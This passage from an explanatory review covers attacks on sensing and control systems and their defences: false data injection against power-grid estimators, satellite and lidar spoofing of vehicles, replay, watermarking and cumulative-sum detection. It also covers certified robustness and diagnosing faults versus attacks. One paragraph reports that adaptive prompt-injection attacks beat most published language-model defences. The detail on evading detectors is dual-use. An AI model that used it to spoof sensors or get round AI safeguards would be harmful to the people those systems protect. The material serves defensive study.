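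To carry out the attack, the attacker must know the current layout of the grid, which changes often as equipment fails or goes out for maintenance. Normally only the control centre has this information. The attacker must also tamper with the meters or their data, and many meters are inside protected substations. People usually take part in the decisions that follow, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids.

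Liu and colleagues weighed these limits differently in the two versions of their work. In 2009 they warned that undetected false data could lead to blackouts over large areas. In 2011 they concluded that such attacks "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". The algebra, which is the same in both versions, proves that some false data can pass the residual check, but it can't show how likely anyone is to gain access to the meters or what operators would do with a false estimate.

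### Nonlinear grids and attackers with less knowledge

Later research has mostly examined whether the attack still works without the linear model or inside knowledge. Alternating-current (AC) grids follow nonlinear equations. According to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), false data calculated from the linear model are more likely to set off an alarm in an estimator that uses the AC equations. An attacker who knows the estimated state can calculate the false data from the AC equations instead and avoid the alarm. According to the same work, even after an alarm the estimator may be unable to track the voltages in part of the grid. Operators would then have a poor view of a physical attack there.

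Xiao and Weng (2026) explain the blind spot geometrically in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They treat each complete set of readings as a point in space. In the three-meter example, the points that fit some state form a flat sheet, and the residual norm is the distance from the readings to that sheet. Adding *Hc* moves the point parallel to the sheet, so the distance stays the same. With the AC equations, the sheet is curved. False data from the linear model move the point in a straight line, which takes it off the curved sheet, so they tend to cause alarms.

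Xiao and Weng argue that the limit comes from the shape of the sheet, whatever the attack. A residual check can't reliably distinguish false readings from normal ones if the false readings stay close enough to the sheet. The same applies to many machine-learning detectors, which learn the sheet from examples but still measure distance to it.

An attacker might therefore learn the shape from past readings without having the grid's equations, but this is harder than it sounds. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, can reproduce every genuine reading perfectly and still produce impossible ones when someone alters the compressed version. In Xiao and Weng's example, each valid reading is a single number that is a square, so it can't be negative. A network that takes the cube root of a reading and then cubes it will reproduce all valid readings exactly,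 but subtracting enough from the cube root makes the output negative, which no real meter could report. To address this, they built the general form of the AC equations into the network and studied it in simulation on six test grids with 14 to 200 buses.

Partial access also makes the attacker's task harder. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) notes that false readings must remain consistent with the ones the attacker can't change, and that studies that overlook this can overstate an attack's impact. Data-driven attacks may also be detectable. In simulations on grids of up to 118 buses, *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) separated attacked readings from normal ones more clearly by adding constraints based on the loops in the grid's layout. An attack learned from data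 can therefore evade the check used in one study and fail a stricter check in another, whereas *a* = *Hc* passes any residual check based on the same *H*.

All of these results come from calculation and simulation. Xiao and Weng mention two real intrusions, Stuxnet and Triton, to illustrate that attacks on power infrastructure are feasible. Stuxnet attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges and Triton attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, but neither falsified a grid's state estimate. They are evidence that intruders can reach well-protected industrial equipment, but a false data injection attack requires more than that access.

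### Why redundancy protects less against an attacker

Engineers install a second sensor because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two sensors is wrong on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both are wrong on one flight in a million. A third sensor lowers this to one in a billion.

Even when failures are accidental, a small departure from independence can make two sensors much more likely to fail together. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, and 1% of those failures have a shared cause, such as ice that disables both at once. The shared cause alone makes both sensors fail on one flight in 100,000, ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

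An attacker needs roughly the sum of the effort required to corrupt each sensor. If corrupting one takes a week, corrupting three takes about three weeks. Adding the third sensor made it a thousand times less likely that all the sensors would be wrong by accident, but it lengthened the attacker's work by only half, from about two weeks to three. The total effort can also be much less than the sum, because an attacker who has learned to fool one sensor can fool a second of the same model more quickly, and one action may affect several sensors, as when a single transmitter misleads all the satellite receivers on a ship. Sometimes the total is more than the sum, because the false readings also have to match each other in time and place.

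Different types of sensor help for this reason. An attacker needs a separate technique for a camera and a lidar, and has to coordinate the two. But the system also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree, and the rule determines how many of them an attacker has to fool. For a car with three sensors that detect obstacles, the numbers are:

| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Sensors to fool to create a false obstacle | Sensors to fool to hide a real one |
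|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 1 | 3 |
| At least two sensors | 2 | 2 |
| All three sensors | 3 | 1 |

No rule makes both attacks hard. Boeing's redesigned system on the 737 MAX uses a version of the rule in the last row. It stops MCAS from acting when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, so an attacker who corrupted either sensor could switch MCAS off. That is acceptable if pilots can fly safely without it, but switching off a car's brakes because its sensors disagreed would itself be a serious failure.

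### How many corrupted sources a system can tolerate

A corrupted component can also give different information to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this case in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In their example, generals surrounding a city have to agree by messenger on whether to attack, but some of them are traitors.

Three generals can't reliably reach agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the order was "retreat". Either the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders, or the other lieutenant is a traitor who is lying about the order. The loyal lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which of them is the traitor. In general, agreement despite *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so one traitor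 requires four and two require seven.

That bound applies to unsigned messages. If every general signs each order with a signature that nobody else can forge, a lying lieutenant can't produce a signed order to retreat, and the loyal generals can agree even if there are more traitors than the bound allows.

The problem came out of research on reliable aircraft computers, not security. A failing circuit can output a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. Engineers call such a fault Byzantine, whether or not anyone intended it. The bound covers both accidents and attacks because it limits how many components are faulty but assumes nothing about how the faulty ones behave.

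A single computer that receives all the readings itself avoids the problem of conflicting messages, and it needs fewer honest sources. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) calculates how many corrupted sensors such a computer can tolerate. The paper first explains why older methods don't carry over. Some control methods assume that disturbances stay within a known range, and others that they follow a known probability distribution, but an attacker can violate both assumptions. Fault detection typically calculates one residual for each expected type of failure, but an attacker can corrupt any combination of sensors, and 30 sensors have more than a billion combinations.

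They therefore let the false readings take any value and limited only the number of corrupted sensors. They also assumed that the system is linear, that its equations are known and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The last assumption is reasonable if calculating the estimate is much faster than taking over a sensor.

Under these conditions, no method can guarantee exact recovery once half the sensors may be corrupted. If two of four thermometers in a tank read 20 degrees and the other two read 30, either pair could be corrupted, and more readings of the same kind would not show which. With five thermometers and at most two corrupted, the uncorrupted ones are always in the majority.

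Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate corruption of fewer than half of their sensors if the computer uses enough successive readings. "Almost all" here means systems whose coefficients have no special pattern, but real systems often have one. A system can tolerate *q* corrupted sensors exactly when any two different states produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

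The three-meter example fails this test even for one corrupted meter, because some pairs of states differ on only two meters. After the accidental error, the readings were (13, 4, 6). The true state is (10, 4) if the first meter is wrong, (13, 7) if the second is wrong, or (13, 4) if the third is wrong. The check detects that a meter is faulty but can't identify which one, and the least-squares estimate of (12, 5) matches none of these states.

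The same condition gives a surprisingly low limit for the 300-bus grid. Liu and colleagues found states that differ on only four of its 1,122 meters, so a single set of readings can't guarantee recovery from more than one corrupted meter. The general limit of just under half would allow up to 560. A system's protection depends on how many sensors respond to each part of its state, and that number can be small even when the system has many sensors.

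Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi also showed how to recover the true state when the condition holds. The computer searches for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings. This search quickly becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows, so they proposed an approximation that minimizes the total size of the mismatches instead of counting them. The approximation is fast, but it can't always correct for as many corrupted sensors.

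The limit on the number of corrupted sensors is an assumption, and an attacker may exceed it. Fang and colleagues point out that methods that rely on most sensors being uncorrupted can perform very badly when that isn't true. The median, for example, resists extreme values only while fewer than half of the values are false. Another family of methods learns what normal sequences of sensor data look like and makes no assumption about how many sensors are corrupted. Its weakness resembles the grid's, because an attacker can replace the readings for one valid path with readings for another, such as those of a car that turned left instead of right. The substituted readings form a normal sequence, so they pass, and the error can be as large as the distance between the two paths.

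### Attacks on fused sensors in vehicles

Sensor fusion was long thought to protect self-driving cars from satellite spoofing in practice, because a false satellite position would conflict with data from the lidar and motion sensors. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this on the localization software in Baidu's Apollo, which used a Kalman filter to combine the three sources and a residual check to reject outliers.

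Fusion limited the error in most cases. Even when Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false signal, the estimated position moved by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of the results. An error had to exceed 90 centimetres to send a car off the road and reach 2.4 metres to move it into oncoming traffic. But in a few cases the error passed two metres and kept growing exponentially.

They called this the take-over effect. In the earlier example of a car passing the 100-metre mark, the Kalman filter gave the satellite measurement a weight of one fifth. If noise raised the uncertainty of the filter's own prediction from 1 metre to 4, that weight would rise to four fifths. False satellite positions that arrive then pull the estimate a long way. The genuine lidar positions now disagree with the estimate, so the outlier check begins to reject them instead of the false data it was meant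 to remove.

An attacker can't produce these moments at will, because they depend on sensor noise and software inaccuracies that are too small to matter on their own. Shen and colleagues designed an attack, FusionRipper, that waits for such a moment and then rapidly increases the false offset.

They evaluated FusionRipper on six recordings of real drives, with up to two minutes for each attempt:

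| Aim | Success with the best settings for each recording | Success with settings found beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Drive the car off the road | At least 97% | 84.2% |
| Drive it into the oncoming lane | At least 91.3% | 80.7% |

The right-hand column is more realistic, since a real attacker wouldn't know the best settings before a drive. The results in both columns depend on the attacker following the car, knowing its position accurately and fully controlling what its satellite receiver reports. The main results also concern one company's software in 2020. The two other fusion programs that Shen and colleagues tried were accurate only to a metre or two, too imprecise for a self-driving car. Their study is strong evidence that a well-regarded fusion system had this weakness, but weaker evidence about the systems now on the road.

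More recent research on satellite spoofing has examined false routes that agree with the car's own motion. A car's motion sensors register its speed and turns but not its absolute position. In a city with a regular street grid, "200 metres, then right" fits many journeys. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false track that fits the car's real movements and the road network can evade fusion filters altogether. It names FusionRipper and a later attack, Ghost Navigator. Such a track is analogous to adding *Hc* because it describes a journey the car could have made.

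Fusion also combines data from the sensors that detect obstacles. Zhang and colleagues survey several attacks on a single sensor that lead to a wrong action only if that sensor dominates the fusion. Other attacks in the survey fool two sensors at once, for example with a physical object that neither the camera nor the lidar detects. Adding the second sensor barely makes such an attack harder.

Attackers could also deceive each sensor separately and make the false data match. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this by adding a false car or pedestrian to each of 400 recorded street scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. They put an image of the object into the camera picture and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detection software reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

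These figures measure how the software responds to an almost perfect forgery. Khan and Hasan copied the false objects from real scenes and inserted them directly into the data, so a good detector ought to find them. Their detection network, PointPillars, was originally designed to use lidar points alone, so the 85.5% alone doesn't show how much the camera image contributed. Testing false lidar points with an unaltered image would show this. In a physical attack, both deceptions would also have to reach the moving car within about a tenth of a second of each other and line up in space.

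*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found few that targeted sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan argue that the software that reconciles the sensors becomes a new dependency that attackers can target directly. FusionRipper supports this for localization. For obstacle detection, the evidence so far mostly shows that a system would accept consistent false data if an attacker could deliver them.

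### Replayed readings and false reports

Replaying old readings is a simpler way to produce consistent data, because genuine readings already agree with each other. An attacker who replays a complete set doesn't need to know *H*, and the readings pass the residual check as they did the first time.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the best-known case. According to Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), one part of its code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the monitoring system in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. Replay is less flexible than false data injection because it can only present readings that have already occurred. Operators can also detect it by comparing the readings with a source that isn't being replayed, or by changing a setting and checking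 whether the readings respond.

Ships' position reports have a different weakness, because there may be nothing to compare them with. The automatic identification system doesn't verify who sent a message. In June 2021, false reports showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. The false tracks had believable speeds and courses, so a check on the tracks alone would have found little wrong. But webcams, which the sender of the messages didn't control, showed both ships still in port.

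Some cars and roadside devices also broadcast their position and speed to nearby vehicles. A false message can report a car that doesn't exist, or report that a real car is braking when it isn't. Comparing several reports helps only if they come from different senders. In a Sybil attack, one transmitter uses many identities and can supply most of the reports by itself. Digital signatures make this harder by tying each message to an approved device, but they don't prove that the message is true.

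A single false sender can mislead a system that gives its report too much influence. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen and colleagues simulated an experimental system that sets traffic lights using cars' own reports. One attacking vehicle could claim to be arriving late at a junction, and the software would keep a light green for it while cars queued on the other roads.

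## Detecting deliberate manipulation and responding safely

Attackers who know a system's model can evade residual checks in industrial control systems as well as in power grids, according to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026). Other defences work only while the attacker lacks something else, such as a secret key, advance knowledge of a random choice or control over enough sensors.

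### Signed navigation messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, now includes proof of origin in its open civil signal through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) gives the service's operational start as 24 July 2025. All trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have an OSNMA-capable tachograph, the device that records driving times.

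OSNMA keeps each key secret until after the satellite has used it. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data, then a short code called a tag, which it computes from the data and the secret key. It publishes the key about half a minute later, when the key is too old for forging new messages. The receiver uses the key to recompute the tag and checks that the result matches the tag it received. A single secret key shared by all receivers would not work, because anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge messages.

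The keys form a chain in which each key is the output of a one-way function applied to the next:

key *i* = hash(key *i* + 1)

Any receiver can run the function forwards to check that a new key leads back to an older one it trusts, but nobody can run it backwards to work out the next key.

Galileo's OSNMA authentication works only if the receiver knows the time. Otherwise, the receiver could accept a message forged with an expired key. It compares the time in the signal with its own clock and typically allows a difference of 30 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, pointed out that this comparison checks only whether the two times agree. Some receivers set their clocks from an outside source that an attacker may also be able to influence. By shifting both times together, the researchers made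 two commercial receivers and two software receivers accept false positions as authenticated. The attack did not break the cryptography, so a trustworthy clock would prevent it.

A delayed rebroadcast is harder to stop because the tag protects the message's content but can't protect its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, received genuine signals near the target and rebroadcast the same messages with a different delay for each satellite. As with forged signals, the differences between the delays determine the false position.

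The rebroadcast took less than 24 milliseconds, far inside the 30-second limit, and moved the computed position by almost 4,000 kilometres. The receivers in the experiment did not verify tags, but the tags would very likely still have matched because the messages were unchanged. The attack also assumed a receiver with no other checks for spoofing.

The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. The EU's space agency (EUSPA) plans to extend OSNMA to GPS navigation data, according to its *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*. A separate service will protect the timing by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure a signal's travel time. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes internal tests that began in December 2025 and a plan to encrypt the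 code on nearly all the satellites during 2026. An attacker will then be unable to generate the code in advance, but could still record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it late.

### Random pulses and sudden silences

A lidar or radar can make false echoes harder to produce by making its own signal unpredictable. This helps most against attacks that depend on prediction. To add a false object at a chosen distance, for example, the attacker needs to know when the next pulse will leave. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that adds false lidar points to mislead a robot about its position. It recommends random pulse timing as a defence and states that the attack needs a known scanning pattern. Flooding the lidar with pulses to hide an object requires much less prediction, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites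 evidence that neither random timing nor coded pulses reliably prevent it from hiding pedestrians.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) explains why coding fails against a flood of false pulses and proposes a remedy. A coded lidar sends pulses in pairs, with a random interval between them, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. A flood contains so many pulses that some pairs have nearly the right interval by chance. The proposed lidar therefore also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their strength, so their echoes keep the same ratio. False pulses have to match both the interval and the ratio to be accepted.

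In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the flooding attack made every measurement fail, but 73% succeeded with the strength check. The researchers scanned the scene at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, not yet in real time. They tested only the existing flooding attack, not one adapted to the new check. An attacker who relayed the lidar's own pulses would copy both the interval and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues wrote that this would need a different defence.

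Shoukry and colleagues (2015) proposed a simpler test in *PyCRA*. The sensor briefly stops transmitting at random times. Genuine echoes stop too, but a false signal continues until the attacker notices the silence, so the sensor can detect the false signal during that delay. The test works only if the attacker can't react before the sensor checks.

Shin and colleagues (2016) showed in *Sampling Race* that an attacker can evade PyCRA's test, which looks for spoofed signals while the sensor's own transmitter is briefly off. A digital sensor takes readings only at intervals, so an attacker who takes readings more often can detect that the transmitter is off and stop spoofing before the sensor's next reading. They built the test into a medical device that counts drops of fluid and bypassed it with cheap electronics. A faster sensor would leave the attacker less time, but the attacker can also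 buy faster equipment.

### Secret changes to a control signal

A controller can check a sensor that emits no signal of its own, such as a temperature probe, by varying what it does to the plant. In *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding small, secret, random changes to the control signal and checking that their effects appear in the measurements. Engineers now call this physical watermarking.

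Suppose a controller keeps a tank at a target temperature. When the temperature is steady, yesterday's readings look like today's, so an attacker can replay them to the controller while changing the real temperature.

The controller now tosses a coin each minute and nudges the temperature up or down by 1 degree. Its model predicts that the next deviation will be half the last one plus the nudge. Yesterday's readings contain the effects of yesterday's nudges, so a replay soon disagrees with the prediction. In this table, all figures are in degrees, and readings are deviations from the target:

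| Minute | Yesterday's nudge | Replayed reading | Today's nudge | Predicted reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0.875 | −1 | −1.125 | 2 |

In the second minute, for example, the controller halves the last reading to 0.5 and subtracts 1, so it expects −0.5. The replayed reading is 1.5, because yesterday's nudge went the other way. The residual always equals yesterday's nudge minus today's, so it is zero only when the two coin tosses agree. The chance that ten pairs in a row agree is one in 1,024.

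A real tank also has random disturbances, so the controller has to compare many residuals with its record of the nudges. If the nudges are small compared with the disturbances, making them a fifth as large means detection takes about 25 times as many readings. Larger nudges expose a replay faster, but they disturb the process even when no one is attacking it.

Watermarking assumes that the attacker has cut off the live readings. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a covert attack, in which the attacker adds a false command and subtracts its exact effect from the live readings. Those readings still contain the effects of the watermark's secret nudges, so the check passes. The attacker needs an accurate model of the plant and the ability to alter both the commands and the readings, which is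 much more than a replay requires.

### Small errors and false alarms

A gradual spoofing attack keeps each residual small, but a cumulative-sum test can detect it when the residuals persist in one direction. The test subtracts an allowance from each residual in that direction and adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

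The lower the threshold, the more often ordinary noise causes an alarm. Engineers have used such tests in factories for decades, and Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* (2009) gives standard figures for noise that follows a bell curve. Here the unit is the typical size (standard deviation) of the noise, and the cumulative tests have an allowance of 0.5:

| Test | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a bias of 0.5 | Readings to detect a bias of 1 |
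|---|---|---|---|
| Any single residual above 3 | 370 | 155 | 44 |
| Cumulative sum above 4 | 168 | 27 | 8 |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 |

The last test detects a bias of 1 about four times as fast as the single-residual test and causes fewer false alarms. But these averages apply to a fault that adds a fixed bias to ordinary noise. An attacker who fully controls the reading can also remove the noise and hold the residuals just below 3, which never triggers the single-residual test, or at 0.5, which never triggers either cumulative test.

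In the Kalman filter example, the filter gave each satellite measurement a weight of one fifth, and the typical residual was 2.24 metres. If such an attacker keeps every residual just below three times that, or 6.7 metres, the estimate moves a further 1.34 metres off course each second. Without other sensors to correct it, the error reaches about 800 metres in ten minutes. A cumulative test with an allowance of 0.5 cuts this to about 130 metres.

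With one reading per second, the single-residual test causes a false alarm about every six minutes, which few operators would tolerate. Raising its limit from 3 to 5 reduces that to one every 20 days, but lets the hidden error grow to about 1,300 metres in the same ten minutes. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers should judge detectors by how far an undetected attacker can push the process at an acceptable rate of false alarms. A detection rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure this.

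### Plausible paths and scenes

Other checks detect physical contradictions. A ship's reported position should not change faster than the ship can travel. A solid object hides whatever is behind it, so lidar points should not appear in its shadow. Zhang and colleagues explain that these checks work because attackers usually lack precision or can't sustain an error across frames. For example, a sticker might hide a sign in only some frames. The checks work best outdoors, where there are many features to compare.

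Detection methods are weaker against an attacker with good control of the input, and detecting an attack doesn't recover the lost data. Nonaka and colleagues note that software can flag a suspicious lidar scan but can't restore an echo that false pulses replaced.

Fang and colleagues tried to catch false paths that some detectors accept because they look normal. Their software uses earlier readings to predict what a sensor that hasn't been tampered with should currently report about the object, and discards sensors whose readings differ too much from the prediction. Against attackers who didn't know about this check, the resulting estimates were almost as good as if the false sensors had been identified in advance.

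They then assumed an attacker who knew the defence. They added further checks and calculated which attack would do the most damage, instead of testing a selection of attacks. Even with many sensors under attack, the worst-case error was close to that of a system that was told which ones were false. However, the defence made the estimates slightly less accurate when nobody was attacking. The prediction still depends on earlier readings that the software classified as genuine, so a misclassification could affect later ones.

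### Robust training and certified bounds

Image classifiers need a different kind of protection, because the camera may record an altered scene accurately. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change that most increases the network's error and trains the network on the result. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this method on a standard set of small colour photographs. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, and 45.8% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A better attack than those they tried could lower the second figure.

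A certified bound rules out every attack within a stated limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, added random noise to many copies of an image and reported the label that the classifier gave most often. If that label wins with probability *p*, no change smaller than this distance can alter the result:

guaranteed distance = *σ* × *z*

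Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here, *p* sets *z*, and the formula gives a distance within which there is guaranteed to be no error. With noise *σ* of 0.25 and a label that wins 99% of the time, the distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. Because the software estimates *p* from a finite number of copies, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

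"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports a classifier tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a guarantee that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter the label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Each image has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly over them would alter each by a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. A 10-by-10-pixel sticker that changed each colour value it covered by half the scale would have a size of 8.7, more than 17 times the limit.

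Stickers need a separate guarantee. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of the image in turn and checks whether the labels agree. It certified correct labels for 62.1% of ImageNet images against any single square patch covering up to 2% of the image. Neither guarantee covers a sign with a written instruction that a model reads correctly and then obeys. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had begun to certify systems that combine several sensors, but that many defences for vehicle software still have no certificate.

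### Attackers who know the defence

Defences without a certificate often fail when someone designs an attack specifically for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers, which stopped standard attacks but left the classifiers' errors in place. New attacks that got around this defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on disrupting the gradient.

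Language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 defences against planted instructions and other manipulative prompts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had shown success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. Those tests may still have been accurate, because they measured how the defences handled existing attacks, much as a failure rate describes past faults.

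### Telling an attack from a fault

When an alarm goes off, the operator needs to know whether to repair a part or look for an intruder. Xue and colleagues warn that responding to a wrong diagnosis can make the damage worse. They propose two detectors, one at each end of the connection between a controller and the machine it controls.

The detector at the controller checks whether the readings it receives fit the commands the controller sent. A second detector, at the machine, runs a copy of the controller to check whether the commands that arrive fit the readings the machine sent. If part of the machine breaks, its readings no longer fit the commands, but the controller still responds to them normally, so only the first detector raises an alarm. Only the second detector raises an alarm if an attacker alters the data travelling between the machine and the controller but keeps it consistent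 with the machine's behaviour.

| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the machine | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Hidden attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and hidden attack |
| No | No | Neither |

In drone simulations, the method recognized faults, replays and covert attacks when each occurred alone, as well as a covert attack combined with a fault. But when a fault occurred during a replay, the old readings hid the fault, and the method diagnosed only an attack. The copy of the controller also needs the real controller's target, so the method currently suits machines with a fixed target or a fixed pattern of targets.

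In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared records after an incident in systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources, tracing a value from the device through the network to the control software. In one case, the device, the network message and the software's log all contained the same abnormal value, which pointed to a fault. In another, the device measured about 1.16 million but the message contained 1.43 million, which pointed to tampering in transit.

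They also constructed a case that defeats the method. A real fault produced an abnormal value, and an attacker slightly changed the value in the network message. The records no longer matched, so the analysis attributed the abnormal value to false data injection and missed the fault. An attacker could use this to send engineers looking for an intruder while a damaged device stayed in service. The evidence is five worked cases, with no accuracy rate.

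Both methods detect where data changed, but not whether the change was deliberate. A false satellite signal or a tone aimed at a gyroscope corrupts the reading before either method compares any records. All later records would agree with each other, and if the methods detected a problem at all, they would probably report a sensor fault. Comparing readings from nearby receivers or different types of sensor is more useful in such cases.

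### Choosing a fallback

A moving vehicle often has to respond before anyone can tell whether a fault or an attack is to blame, but some responses are sensible in both cases. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 60 to 30 km/h cuts it from about 20 metres to 5. The slower car is more likely to stop in time for a pedestrian its lidar has missed, whether the cause is dirt or a laser. If a ship's satellite receiver disagrees with several independent instruments, the ship can ignore it without first finding out whether the antenna is broken.

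Safety responses such as stopping help an attacker whose aim was to trigger them. A car that stops for a wall that isn't there, as Sato and colleagues' test vehicle did, does what the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which ordinary objects in carefully chosen places made planning software brake or take detours unnecessarily. Checking the sensors would not have helped, because the objects were real.

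Ignoring a sensor can be just as harmful. The FusionRipper attack, for example, made Apollo's outlier check reject genuine lidar positions. An attacker could also disable a reliable sensor to make the system depend on one that is easier to spoof.

Engineers can estimate how often accidental faults will trigger a fallback, and these faults usually happen at random places. An attacker can trigger the fallback repeatedly and choose where it happens, such as in a tunnel or on a busy motorway. A car that stops in its lane once in several years because of a broken sensor may be acceptable, but the same design is dangerous if someone at the roadside can stop the car at will. Slowing down first, then pulling off the road if the problem continues, is less useful to an attacker than an immediate stop and gives the car more time to check with its other sensors whether a detected obstacle is real.

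Handing control to a person helps if that person has time to act and a source of information that the attacker hasn't corrupted. The warning light on the reef gave the pilot of the Rosco Poplar both. Frequent false alarms make people more likely to dismiss a correct alert, as the traffic operator on shore did. A driverless car may have nobody to hand over to, so its fallback has to work with whatever sensors are still trustworthy.

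## How feasible the attacks are outside the laboratory

Spoofed satellite navigation signals already disrupt airliners and merchant ships, while most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. For most other attacks on cameras, lidars and recognition software, the evidence comes from experiments on a single sensor or program. Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to systems in service.

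### From a false reading to hard braking

An attack that fools one component may not change how the vehicle moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew a graph for each attack in their survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, to work out what else would have to go wrong before anyone was in danger.

Each graph starts with a physical attack, such as false lidar echoes, and ends with a physical effect, such as a collision. The points in between are errors inside the system. An arrow from one error to the next carries a condition, for example that the lidar outweighs the camera in sensor fusion. If the attacker can't meet a condition, that path is closed. The graphs rate attacks and errors on several attributes, including these three:

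| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker can't control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts for one frame | The error affects several frames, but not consistently | The error appears in every frame |
| Intensity | The error is unnoticeable or looks like an ordinary fault | The error is noticeable but has a limited effect | The error is clearly larger than an ordinary fault |

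An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't score above medium for continuity. Other attributes are the false object's distance from the vehicle and whether the vehicle is moving.

In one example, an attacker spoofs lidar echoes of a car to make the target vehicle brake hard. On the shorter of the graph's two paths to that result, the detector reports a car just ahead and the planner brakes. This path requires the fake car to appear very close, where lidar spoofing is hardest.

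The longer path begins with a ghost car at medium range. The ghost never has to come close, but the attacker has to keep its movement consistent from frame to frame. The tracker registers it as a vehicle, the prediction software calculates that it will cross the target's route, and the planner brakes to avoid the expected collision. Zhang and colleagues considered this path more feasible, based on published results for its separate steps, but they didn't test the whole path on a car.

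Two specialists drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers in the field later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. The graphs are more useful for finding a missing step than for estimating how often an attack would succeed.

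### What usually stops an attack

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Many of the other 55 might fail against it, because an object that vanishes from the lidar data can still appear in the camera image. But some might succeed, as the FusionRipper attack on Apollo's localization software did.

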